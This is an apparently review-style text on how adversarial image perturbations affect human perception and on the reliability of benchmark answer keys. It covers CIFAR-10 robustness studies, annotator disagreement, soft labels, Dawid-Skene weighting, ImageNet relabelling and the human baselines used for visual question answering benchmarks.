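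Any noise makes a brief image harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps the amount of noise but breaks its alignment with the object. Most participants were less accurate with the upright version: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, with slightly larger perturbations of up to 40 levels, both options were wrong; participants might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the class that the perturbation favoured more often than chance, so the perturbations influenced their answers as well as degrading the picture.

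With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues took this as proof that they had fooled their participants rather than changed the object's class. They noted that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than labels people give by eye.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 levels. In three experiments with 389, 396 and 389 online participants, two altered versions of the same photograph stayed on the screen until the participant chose one. One experiment paired, for example, a cat photograph altered to raise networks' confidence in "cat" with the same photograph altered to lower it, and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the version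 the networks favoured about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance.

Sharpening or blurring could explain that result, so another experiment perturbed both versions of each picture towards something that was not in it. For example, one version of an omelette might be changed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People tended to choose the first as more cat-like and the second as more truck-like, with a bias of 5 to 7 points. The bias was the same size in the remaining experiment, which compared a perturbation with its mirror image.

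These biases are reliable but very small. With changes of 2 levels, people chose the predicted version in 52% of trials of the omelette kind, while a network that was not used to make the images chose it in 85.3%. Cohen's d, the average bias divided by the spread between participants, was about 0.2 in all three experiments. When participants had to classify a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16 levels. People are evidently sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks, but these images are not shared illusions, because people still answer the benchmark question correctly.

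Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by changing which network they attacked. They compared versions of ResNet50 with and without adversarial training. Their 119 online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations computed against the ordinary network barely affected participants' answers, but perturbations of the same size computed against an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of them. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

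A likely reason is that an ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that people ignore, so an attack can succeed by changing only those patterns. Adversarial training prevents this, so an attack that still works has to alter features that people use too. If so, the benchmark becomes less reliable as networks improve, because attacks that fool a better network are more likely to change what the picture shows.

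However, Gaziv and colleagues used larger perturbations than the usual bound allows. They limited the total size of a change, the square root of the sum of its squared values, to 30. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in their images, this is 30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077 per value, or about 20 levels out of 255. Changing every value by 8 levels would give a total size of only 12.2. The experiment therefore does not show whether the assumption fails at 8/255.

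### The images that defeat the best CIFAR-10 network

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated why CIFAR-10 was so hard to defend in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The best accuracy at the time was about 71% on attacked images and close to 100% on unaltered ones. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. The curves levelled off near 90% accuracy on attacked images, even with unlimited computing power and ideal training images. Their own best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered photographs. Either the curves were wrong, or an observer could no longer find the right answer for roughly a tenth of the attacked images.

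To decide between these, they collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three people sorted each image into one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at their own pace and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, the fourth judge, did the same. The three people then classified the unaltered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This rule was meant to discount lucky guesses, since a person choosing at random among ten classes is right a tenth of the time. Under this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

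Bartoldson and colleagues describe two kinds of invalid image, ambiguous images that show no clear object and deceptive images that show an object of the wrong class. The network and most of the people give the same wrong answer for a deceptive image. About 284 of the 727 images (39%) were deceptive. In the printed examples, the attacks seem to have added features of birds, deer or dogs. If the original label still counts as correct, the deceptive images are shared illusions. The ambiguous ones are not, though error consistency would also count many of them as joint failures.

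Removing the 727 images raises both the network's score and the estimate for people:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71% | 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 9,046 / 10,000 = 90.46% | 8,945 / 9,273 = 96.46% |

The human estimate is partly an assumption. On average, the three people were right on about 1,675 of the 2,629 images. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, which brings the total to 9,046 out of 10,000. Of the 1,902 valid images, people were right on about 1,574, which brings the total to 8,945 out of 9,273 when invalid images are excluded.

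Removing the invalid images raises the network's score by nearly six points and people's by six, so the gap between them barely changes, from 16.75 points to 16.97. Bartoldson and colleagues present their results as a more optimistic view of progress towards human-level robustness, and in one respect they are right. A network that seemed 26 points short of a perfect score is only about 17 points short of the human estimate. But that improvement comes from testing people, not from deleting the invalid images.

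### How firm the human estimate is

The judges did not see the 7,371 images that the network got right. If people misread 5% of them, the human estimate on the full test would fall from 90.46% to about 86.8%. Some of those images may also be invalid, meaning that people no longer see the original object even though the network still gives its label. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. Leaving the other images unchecked affects the network's score less than the human estimate. If 200 of them were invalid, the network's revised score would be 7,171 / 9,073 = 79.04% instead of 79.49%.

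The three human judges were members of the research team, and they were informed on the web page that the images were perturbed. GPT-4 was right on 44.12% of the images, compared with about 64% for the average person, yet its vote could make an image valid if one unsure person agreed. In a pilot test, telling GPT-4 in the prompt that some images might have been attacked improved its performance by about 5%, so the number of valid images depends slightly on the wording of the prompt.

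The rule is also lenient, so it may count invalid images as valid. Suppose a picture looks equally like a deer and a horse, and each of the four judges picks one at random. At least two will choose the original label 11 times out of 16. A picture also counts as valid if one person confidently sees the horse while the other two confidently see a dog.

Other errors push the count up. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some are hard to recognise before anyone alters them. People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions. Whether that drop is relative or in percentage points, they must have misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. The network also misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test photographs without any attack, and these are included in its 2,629 failures. Images that people couldn't recognise before the attack are poor test items,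 but not because of the attack. The unaltered photographs could serve as matched controls, because an attack has made an image invalid only if people recognise the object before the change and not after it.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite as support that their human estimate, 90.46%, is close to the accuracy at which their curves flatten out. How close depends on the curve. Two of their formulas cover ideal training images, with remaining losses of 0.48 and 0.52. Under their conversion, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, these correspond to accuracies of 89.8% and 86.8%. The match is encouraging, but the numbers are not precise enough for a difference of less than a point to mean much.

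*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) offers a little support from outside the team. It describes showing a lecture audience two images altered within 8/255 to mislead a different kind of defended classifier. The audience mostly took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. They chose from a short list of classes, and Fort gives no counts, so this is little more than an anecdote. The share of invalid images on CIFAR-10 remains very uncertain. The evidence that deceptive images exist is better, because in about 284 cases at least two of three people with unlimited time repeated the network's wrong answer.

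### Removing, relabelling or scoring separately

The record has hardly moved since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack alone. But RobustBench also reports a stronger attack, which lowers MeanSparse to 73.10%, just below the original. Undefended classifiers reach 99.5% on the unaltered photographs, about 26 points higher. With progress this slow, it matters how much of that gap a network could ever close.

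Removing invalid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, has a logical flaw. A network is robust on a photograph of a horse only if no permitted perturbation misleads it, and AutoAttack finds one that does. Even if people can't see the horse in that version either, the network may still fail on another version in which they can, and removing the photograph leaves this unchecked. The perturbation is also specific to the network under attack, so a list of images excluded for one network may not suit another.

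A fairer standard would require the right answer on every permitted version in which people still recognise the object. By that standard, this network's score is between 73.71%, if all 727 photographs have such a version that misleads it, and 80.98%, if none has. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend designing attacks that produce only valid images, which would narrow the range. But the attacking program would then need to predict what people will see, and if it uses another model to do so, that model may make mistakes too.

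If each deceptive image were relabelled with the answer most people chose, the network would be marked correct on about 284 more images and score 76.55%. Relabelling makes sense for the appearance question, "What does this picture look like?", because people's answers are the right key for it, but not for the physical-fact question, "What did the camera photograph?", which the network and the people both got wrong. Relabelling would also hide the fact that a change of at most 8 levels was enough to get the same mistake past both the software and a human checker, which anyone defending a system needs to know.

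Scoring the images separately avoids these problems:

| Result under attack | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, most people give the same wrong answer | about 284 | 2.8% |

This seems the best remedy, because readers can work out either of the other scores from it and see what each leaves out. It also gives the number that matters for supervision, which is the share of the network's failures that a human checker would probably have approved. On about 11% of the failures, most people made the same mistake as the network.

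Invalid images can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse altered by the weaker attack they use in adversarial training. It now looks to people like a dog, a horse or something in between, but its training label is still "horse". A network that learns from many such images learns to contradict what people see rather than inherit their illusions. Bartoldson and colleagues give only this example, and didn't measure how common such images are or whether leaving them out would improve the network.

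### Where classifiers and people disagree

The evidence for shared mistakes comes mainly from slightly altered photographs and from networks with strong defences, and agreement is weaker elsewhere. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed a study in which Zhou and Firestone had shown people strange patterns that networks confidently classify as familiar objects. In one experiment, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 patterns, and about 90% of participants counted as agreeing with the network more than chance would predict. But participants needed only two matches out of 48 to count, and half of those with a single match were counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing even if they had been blindfolded. The average participant matched the network on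 about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% by chance.

Their own experiments showed how much people's agreement with the network depends on the answer options. One of their ten patterns was a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano. When the three other labels came at random from a list, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also suited the pattern (here a lighter, a missile and a table lamp), the figure fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. With the random labels, people had used colour and shape to rule out absurd options, which looked like agreement with the network.

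Most of these stimuli were abstract patterns, so the results don't contradict those of Gaziv or Bartoldson and their colleagues. But the later work has the same problem with answer options. Fort's audience chose from a short list, and Bartoldson and colleagues' judges had to pick one of ten classes even when an image looked like none of them. The definition of a deceptive image doesn't require high confidence. Adding the option "none of these" would separate people who see a dog from people who choose "dog" only because it is the least bad answer.

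Even the most robust networks confidently classify images that mean nothing to people. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They did this with 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including one from Bartoldson and colleagues. Nearly all the resulting images still looked like noise, although a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. Salvatore and colleagues also estimated that real photographs of a class vary in about 10 independent directions, while the images that a network assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones.

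Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, paired up four adversarially trained networks and searched the output of an image generator for pictures that the two networks in a pair confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people each judged 168 of the resulting 1,008 images by choosing between the two networks' labels, so ten people judged each image. On the images made with a given network, its label matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other nine people matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks matched people's choices no more often on images where all ten people agreed.

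The figures near 50% are partly a result of the design. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches whichever label a person chooses, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. The experiment could still have revealed a network that matched people's choices far more often than the others did. In simulations that used one network's predictions in place of human judgements, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four came close to this with real people.

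Networks that were not used to make the images give a better idea of how well networks and people agree in general. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more adversarially trained networks, which matched people on 60.7% to 73.2% of judgements, with an average of 67.3%. Two people matched each other on 81.3%. The researchers found no sign that more robust networks matched people more closely. The images do not come from photographs of a lion or a race car, so people's choices are the only available standard for scoring the networks. The results therefore show that networks and people judge the images differently, but not that either is wrong.

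Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images very close to real photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues' attacked images are that close, but the generated images needn't be, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. How the images were chosen also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the failures of a single network and asked whether people shared them. Reznik and colleagues kept only images on which two networks disagreed, so their test excluded any image that misled both networks and people in the same way.

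## Ambiguous images and annotators who disagree

The people who judged Reznik and colleagues' generated images disagreed with one another on nearly one judgement in five. A consensus label discards this disagreement, so an image that six out of ten annotators call a lion gets the same label as one that all ten call a lion. The minority votes can show where an answer key is doubtful, but only if evaluators know why the annotators disagreed.

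Disagreement has at least four causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator clicks "truck" for an obvious frog | Dropping or discounting that annotator |
| An unclear question | Does a toy gun count as a gun? | A definition |
| Missing information | A tiny photograph could show a cat or a dog | A sharper photograph, or evidence from elsewhere |
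| Several valid readings | A photograph shows a keyboard and a mouse, but the form allows one label | Accepting both answers |

Vote counts alone don't reveal why annotators split 60/40. Attention checks catch some of the carelessness. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used them when collecting CIFAR-10H, the dataset of human votes on CIFAR-10 photographs described in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They inserted an obvious photograph after every 20 and dropped 14 of 2,571 participants for scoring below 75% on these. Asking the same person again also helps, because a careless answer will often change, while someone who thinks a toy gun is a gun will probably still think so next week.

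Missing information and several valid readings are harder to tell apart. If a blurred photograph shows either a cat or a dog, one answer is wrong, but the image doesn't show which. Both answers are right for a photograph that shows a keyboard and a mouse. Some photographs could go in either row of the table, depending on the question asked.

### The dress

In February 2015 a badly lit photograph of a lace dress spread across the internet because people couldn't agree on its colours. *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph* (Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway, 2015) reports that, of 1,401 people asked to describe the dress in their own words, 57% called it blue and black, 30% white and gold, 11% blue and brown, and 2% something else. When 28 of them answered again a few days later, only three changed their answer, so carelessness explains little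 of the split.

"What colours is this dress?" could be a question about the pixels, which are measurably blue and brown, or about the real garment, which is blue and black according to *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*. It could also be a question about how the dress looks, in which case the answer depends on who is looking.

People probably disagree about the dress's colours because human vision corrects for the colour of the light. *What Is the Correct Answer about The Dress' Colors?* explains that a light blue patch could be white cloth in the shade or blue cloth in bright light. Someone who unconsciously assumes the dress is in shade sees it as white and gold.

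Morimoto, Fukuda and Uchikawa (2021), in *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis*, calculated what lighting would fit a later ambiguous photograph of a shoe, which looks grey and turquoise to most people and pink and white to others. Depending on how bright they assumed the light to be, anything from yellowish light of 4,500 kelvin to very blue light of 20,000 kelvin fitted almost equally well. Their earlier analysis of the dress had shown a similar pattern.

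Adding information about the light removes most of the disagreement. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues placed the dress in a scene whose overall tint made the lighting obvious, most people reported the colours expected under that lighting. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, scrambled the photograph to reduce its lighting cues, and this also reduced the difference between 24 people who saw white and gold and 24 who saw blue and black.

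The photograph lacks the information needed to determine the garment's color, and the people who answered "white and gold" were wrong about that color. They were as right as anyone else about how the garment appeared. A benchmark that stored the majority answer would have the correct key for the garment's color but an incorrect one for the colors of the pixels.

Even the success with the dress depends on how people viewed the picture. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that "white and gold" became more common as the image got larger and less common when they blurred it. The form of the question matters too. Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* describes an experiment in which students matched the dress to colour patches, and their choices spread along a continuum. When the same students had to name the colours, most gave one of the two famous answers.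 Lafer-Sousa and colleagues did find three clusters in their own matching data, so having to name the colours doesn't create the whole division, though it may make the division look sharper than it is.

### Keeping the votes as a soft label

A dataset can store a soft label for each image, which is the share of annotators who gave each answer, instead of a single answer. CIFAR-10H has soft labels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, based on 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its photographs are small. On sharp pictures of clearly different objects, people make too few errors for 50 judgements per image to be very informative.

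The usual way to score a model against a soft label is cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) ln q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of annotators who chose class c, q(c) is the probability the model gives to that class, and the sum runs over all classes. A lower score is better. The logarithm makes the penalty severe when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose.

Suppose 60% of annotators call an animal a cat and 40% call it a dog. One model assigns 60% probability to "cat" and 40% to "dog", and another assigns 99% to "cat".

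- The 60/40 model scores −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.31 + 0.37 ≈ 0.67.
- The 99/1 model scores −0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.01 + 1.84 = 1.85.

The lowest possible cross-entropy on this item is 0.67, reached when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares. If the dataset stored only the winning label, "cat", the two models would have the same accuracy, and their cross-entropy ranking would reverse, with 0.51 for the 60/40 model and 0.01 for the 99/1 model.

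The 60/40 model is preferable if the aim is to predict what people will say. If the aim is to identify the animal, preferring it needs a further argument, because the animal either is a cat or isn't. The argument is that perhaps about 60% of all the photographs that split annotators 60/40 show cats, in which case 60/40 is also the best forecast of what the animal is. Peterson and colleagues assume something like this when they use the votes to estimate how likely each class is, given the image. This assumption is plausible for blurred photographs but false for any image that misleads most people in one direction. The vote shares are also imprecise, since a 60% share of 51 votes has a standard error of about seven points.

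Their training experiment supports the assumption on average. They trained eight kinds of network, once with soft labels and once with ordinary ones, and scored both versions against the ordinary class labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar pictures, such as zebras that counted as horses. Cross-entropy on the less similar pictures improved much more, from 2.9 to 1.8. In separate tests, the networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong. The annotators' doubts evidently contained information about the objects.

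### Weighting the annotators

A soft label counts every vote equally, though some annotators are more reliable than others. In 1979 Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both the answers and the annotators' reliability when nobody knows the truth. It can start from the majority vote as a provisional answer to each item. From these answers, it calculates how often each annotator says "dog" when the answer is "cat", and so on for every pair of classes. With those error rates it recalculates how probable each answer is for each item, and it repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. The recalculation uses

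P(k | votes) ∝ P(k) × Π_j P(annotator j's vote | k)

where k is a possible true answer, P(k) is how common that answer is overall, and Π_j multiplies across the annotators.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, Anna is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Anna says "dog" while Ben and Carl say "cat". The odds for "dog" are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)² = 19 × 0.44 ≈ 8.4 to 1, so the method assigns "dog" a probability of about 89%, whereas a majority vote would result in "cat".

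Multiplying the terms is only valid if the annotators' errors are independent given the truth. If the animal is a dog, learning that Ben made a mistake must not change the probability that Carl made it too. An image that misleads people breaks this assumption. If five annotators who are each right 80% of the time all say "cat", the method calculates odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1 that it is a cat. But if a misleading shadow made all five give the same answer, their votes contain no more information than one vote, and the odds should be 4 to 1.

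The method can also penalize an annotator who sees correctly. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, it would estimate 90% accuracy for an annotator who judged every image correctly and 100% for the others, so the only correct votes on the illusions would count for less.

### What expert review changed on ImageNet

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene method in the first of the two relabellings of ImageNet's validation set. The original annotators had seen a photograph with one proposed class and said whether the photograph contained it. An annotator asked only about "quill" can think it a fair description of a feather boa. Beyer and colleagues therefore showed annotators as many as eight candidate labels together, chosen from the original label and the predictions of six models. Five people judged each set, answering "yes" or "no" only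 if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise.

Beyer and colleagues compared two ways of combining raters' votes with experts' labels, and found that Dawid-Skene worked somewhat better than majority voting. For animals, they added the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote, because those labels drew indirectly on expert websites. This was a sensible precaution, since all five raters might make the same mistake about a breed or species, and Dawid-Skene could not have corrected it.

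The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163. The original labels were 90.02% accurate when scored against the new ones, slightly below two of the best classifiers of the time.

The comparison also showed that models had learned which of several correct labels the old answer key was likely to contain. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked at random among the valid labels would match the key about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. This is clear evidence that training on human labels can pass on quirks of the labelling procedure, although these quirks are conventions rather than illusions.

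Beyer and colleagues sent only 24,889 of the 50,000 images to the raters. For the rest, all six models agreed with the original label, so the researchers kept it without further review. This saved a lot of work, but any illusions the models shared with the original annotators would have gone undetected in those images.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, used a panel of five expert reviewers instead of crowd workers. The panel examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one large classifier made on a 20,000-image part of the validation set, for which an earlier panel had listed several valid labels per image. The title comes from a photograph labelled "dough" that the model classified as a bagel, a very clear example of an ambiguous question.

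The panel overturned 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes because the model was right, the answer was unclear or the stored label was faulty. That raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The panel rated about 40% of the remaining 378 errors as major, such as calling a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Since the panel reviewed only apparent mistakes, its review could not lower the score.

The panel discussed every new prediction on which its five members disagreed. In a fair number of cases, one member had noticed evidence that the other four had missed, and a plain majority vote would have lost it. In one photograph, the model had called a yellow car a taxi, though nothing else on the car marked it as one. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, and then looked beyond the photograph for pictures of the city's taxis, which showed the same model of car and the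 same licence plates.

In the latest relabelling, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), 33.3% of the images contain objects from more than one class and 3.8% contain no object from any class, whereas Beyer and colleagues' labels give more than one class for only 14.9%. Part of the difference comes from the instructions. The annotators at first labelled every object they could find, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so the team restricted the task to objects that stand out at first sight. The team also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and added special tags for such cases. They had expected to settle the rules in advance, but the annotators kept finding images that the rules didn't cover.

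### Votes on facial expressions

Someone can usually check what an object in a photograph is, but it is harder to check what emotion a face shows. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11,697 short videos of faces from the DFEW dataset. Ten annotators had each assigned one of seven emotions to every video, and the majority vote counts as the correct answer. If six people vote "neutral" and four vote "sad", a model that answers "sad" gets the same score as one that answers "angry", which nobody chose.

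Pandey and colleagues counted how often a model's error matched a minority vote. They included only videos on which the annotators disagreed and the model chose one of the seven emotions, but not the majority's. Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, made 4,153 such errors without any training on the dataset, and 61.69% of them matched an emotion that at least one annotator had chosen.

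The 61.69% match rate means little by itself, because a model that says "sad" too often will sometimes match a minority vote by luck. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers grouped videos with the same majority emotion and the same number of majority votes, then shuffled the model's wrong answers among the videos in each group. If 30% of the errors in a group are "sad", a video whose only minority vote is "sad" has a 30% chance of a match after shuffling. The match rate averaged 43.13% over 5,000 shuffles, and no shuffle reached 61.69%. About 770 more errors therefore matched a minority vote than the model's general tendency to favor certain answers would explain.

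The excess remained on videos where nine of the ten annotators agreed. Among Qwen3-VL's errors there, 44.94% matched the single dissenting vote, compared with 31.01% after shuffling. At least some of the dissenters were therefore responding to something on the screen, since carelessness wouldn't make a person and a model pick the same emotion for the same video more often than chance. That something could be a real sign of sadness or a shadow across the mouth, and the experiment can't establish which.

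Training on the majority labels raised the model's accuracy from 58.13% to 75.40%. Errors that no annotator supported, including missing answers, fell from 19.97% of all videos to 8.92%, while errors that matched a minority vote fell only from 21.90% to 15.69%. Most of the remaining errors therefore matched an answer that some annotators gave, and these may not be errors at all.

The annotators' votes are the right answer key for "Which emotion does this face seem to express?", because that question is about appearance. They don't establish what the person in the video felt, which Pandey and colleagues stress remains unknown. This is true even of the 3,114 videos on which all ten annotators agreed. When a system reports that someone is sad, its score on such a benchmark supports only the claim that observers would probably call that person sad.

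### Images made to divide people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, deliberately created ambiguous images. An adversarial attack pushes an image across a classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier rates two answers as equally likely. Wei and colleagues instead looked for images on the boundary, hypothesizing that people would disagree about what they show.

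The researchers generated handwritten digits with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they adjusted the image using one of two methods. The first method pushed a single classifier towards equal probabilities for two digits, such as 3 and 7. The second used two classifiers, pushing one towards "3" and the other towards "7". The diffusion model kept the images looking like handwriting, whereas images made by attacking a classifier directly often don't.

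Wei and colleagues made 20,000 images and had 400 people classify 500 each. They excluded 154 participants for failing attention checks, a far larger share than in CIFAR-10H. This left 116,715 answers from 246 people. An image counted as a success if at least 80% of its answers went to the two intended digits and each digit got at least 10%. If one digit got less than 10%, the image counted as biased. Successes and biased images together made up nearly 80% of the total, and people disagreed to some extent on more than half of the images.

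The standard for success is weaker than it sounds, because each image has only about six answers. Five votes for "3" and one for "7" would count as a success, and the one vote could be a slip. Predicting each person's answers gave better evidence that the disagreement is real. The researchers trained networks on the whole group's answers and then adjusted a copy to each participant. The personal copies predicted their participants' answers about five percentage points better than the group network did, and predictions improved for 241 of the 246 people. Random slips would not be predictable this way, so people must differ consistently in how they read these digits.

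In a second experiment with 18 people, Wei and colleagues used pairs of personal networks to design images that one person should read as one digit and another person as a different digit. Paired participants disagreed about these images only about 3 percentage points more often than about the earlier ones, but when they disagreed, they did so in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often.

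A classifier's uncertainty was a poor predictor of human uncertainty. For one type of network, the correlation was 0.08 before training on people's answers and 0.74 afterwards. The images were designed to make classifiers uncertain, so the network's uncertainty may have varied little before that training, which would lower the correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people and models are uncertain about the same images.

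These synthetic digits also have no correct label beyond the distribution of annotators' votes, because nobody wrote them intending a particular digit. A photograph of a horse that becomes ambiguous after an attack is still a photograph of a horse.

### When everybody agrees

All of these methods rely on disagreement, and so do agreement statistics. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, measure how consistently annotators mark objects in images, using Krippendorff's alpha:

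α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. By convention, an α of 0.8 or above counts as near-perfect agreement. If every annotator reports the same illusion, D_o is 0 and α is 1, the highest possible value. As Morimoto and colleagues note, ordinary colour illusions deceive people in the same way. The dress attracted so much attention because, unusually, people disagree about its colours.

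Soft labels don't help when every annotator makes the same mistake. If all 51 annotators call a dog a cat, the soft label is 100% cat. A model that gives 99% to dog and 1% to cat then gets a cross-entropy loss of 4.61, while one that gives 99% to cat gets 0.01.

Recording annotators' hesitation and confidence should help detect weak illusions, and famous ones where what people know conflicts with what they see, even when everyone gives the same answer. It is less promising for a strong and unfamiliar illusion. People are slow and unsure when two answers seem about equally good, and a strong illusion makes one answer seem clearly better. If a pair of fins makes a line look 10% longer, viewers should answer about as quickly and confidently as they would if the line really were 10% longer. This prediction is easy to test with a matched control that has no fins and a real 10% difference. Asking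 raters to be 95% sure, as Beyer and colleagues did, removes doubtful answers but not confident mistakes.

Better evidence supports having annotators view the image in different ways. Changes in size, blur and lighting cues all altered the colours people reported for the dress, and most people call its pixels blue and brown when they see them alone on a neutral background. The same approach could expose an illusion that all annotators share. One group would see the whole chequered board with its shadow, and another would see only the two grey squares, cut out and placed side by side. Each group might be unanimous, but the two groups would contradict each other. The dataset would have to record which version each annotator saw, because pooling the votes would make the image look merely ambiguous.

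This only works if the change removes whatever misleads people. Enlarging the Müller-Lyer figure leaves the fins in place, so somebody has to suspect the fins first, or try many crops and hope one breaks the illusion. A contradiction between the groups also doesn't show which one is right. With the chequered board, people who see the isolated squares judge the greys in the image correctly. With the dress, people who see isolated patches get the pixel colours right but the cloth's colours wrong, and a view with good lighting cues would be better for judging the cloth.

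A different view also doesn't help when annotators lack the knowledge to identify what they see. ImageNet originally labeled one photograph of a snake "Saharan horned viper", but the animal is a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* confirmed the correction with a reverse image search, which traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

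## Questions that people miss and models answer correctly

Most people can't tell a sidewinder from a horned viper because they lack the knowledge. People also miss things that they would recognise in a larger picture or with more time. How often this happens depends on the test conditions, which papers seldom describe. *HumanVQA*, from November 2026, includes an audit of 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 give no human baseline, meaning a score for people on the same questions, and another 28 give one without the number of participants. Only one paper states a time limit for participants, and only one gives the screen resolution. Claims that a model is "superhuman" often rest on such poorly documented baselines.

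### Four ways of looking at the same picture

The researchers drew 96 questions at random from each of ten benchmarks to measure how much the viewing conditions matter. They reduced each of the 960 questions to two options, the stored answer and one wrong answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A hundred people took this test online and 20 took it in a laboratory, while 33 others answered 192 of the questions with the original two to five options. In total, the 153 participants completed 35,136 trials. The picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds, generally too briefly for an eye movement, or for as long as the participant wanted. Participants saw the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. The table gives the online results for the two-option questions.

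| Condition | Picture | Question | Human accuracy | κ between one participant and the rest | Models that scored higher, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After | 66.9% | 0.37 | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before and after | 68.7% | 0.39 | 13 |
| Free viewing | No limit | After | 75.8% | 0.51 | 7 |
| Guided search | No limit | Before and after | 81.0% | 0.63 | 6 |

Seven models score above people in the top row and below them in the bottom row, though the models' answers are the same in both. Knowing the question in advance raised people's accuracy by about five points when they had time to look, but by less than two when they only had a glimpse. The gap between the top and bottom rows was widest on RealWorldQA, at 24.4 points. The answer format mattered at least as much. On the 192 questions that people also answered with the original options, their accuracy under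 guided search was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with all of them.

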